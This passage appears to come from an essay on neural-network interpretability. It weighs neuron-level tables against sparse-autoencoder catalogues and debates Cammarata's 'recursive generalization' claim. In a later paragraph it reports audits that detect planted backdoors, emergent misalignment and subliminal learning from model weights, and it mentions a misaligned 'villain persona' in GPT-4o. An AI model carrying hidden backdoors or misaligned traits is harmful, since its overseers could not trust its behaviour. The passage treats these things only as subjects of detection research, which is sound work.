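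A stricter definition would not answer Nanda's other objection, which is that even if researchers can make sense of much of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. As Hindustan Times relates it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Cammarata replies, in effect, that completeness gets easier as more neurons are explained, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. This is the basic hope behind the tabulation strategy, and no one has yet mapped enough of a large language model to test it.

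According to IBTimes UK, Yudkowsky answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz reads him as slightly less pessimistic than before. Yudkowsky's test on Manifold requires a pattern whose meaning researchers did not already know in 2006. The essay's neurons for V shapes and do-it-yourself would do little to meet it, because people already knew about both.

### The wrong table or the wrong idea

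On one reading of these events, tabulation was right but the laboratories tabulated the wrong thing. A neuron table avoids some of the worst problems of SAE catalogues because its entries are part of the model. Two teams studying the same model get the same neurons without having to agree on a random seed, a width or a sparsity penalty. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, a task on which earlier work had needed far more neurons than latents. Publishers have started to respond. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced tables of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

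Most neurons change when the same model is trained again from a different starting point. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons reliably fired on the same inputs in every copy. A table that describes one model's neurons very well may therefore be of little use for understanding another model.

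The other reading is that the field spent years going in the wrong direction because of a mistaken concept. OpenAI's table of 307,200 neurons has been public since 2023, and no one found recursive generalization in it. More entries would not have helped, because people already believed most entries were unreadable. Cammarata needed to ask a different question about pictures he had seen hundreds of times, which is close to what supporters of deconfusion recommend.

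Yet the mistaken concept rested on very little data. The circuit that first suggested superposition in a real network appeared to spread a car feature across dog neurons. It was the only such circuit that Cammarata and his co-authors showed, and he says he never saw another. A broader survey of circuits in 2020 might have exposed the error before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Cammarata corrected it by studying neurons for months and watching them grow, without first defining a feature. On balance the episode favours tables over definitions, but it counts against building a large table on an explanation drawn from a few striking examples.

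That judgement depends on Cammarata being mostly right, and a better table may not be more useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple search to pick neurons for practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a result similar to that for SAE latents. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods and better than steering with most latents.

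A promising regularity from the same study is that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions that neurons already had. Shone and Dunlap looked for this in models with planted backdoors, in emergent misalignment, and in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They used the regularity to build audits that find the trained behaviour from the weights. The finding also agrees with OpenAI's explanation of the villain persona in GPT-4o, which came from a dictionary of latents, so two different kinds of table now support it.

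Recursive generalization has had no such independent test. Researchers could mix the texts that activate two randomly chosen neurons, present them as a single neuron's, and count how often judges find "one main job". If judges accept many of these fakes, the 90 per cent figure means little. If they reject nearly all of them, and training checkpoints show the intermediate steps in neurons that Cammarata has never seen, the tables will have produced a law about how networks learn.
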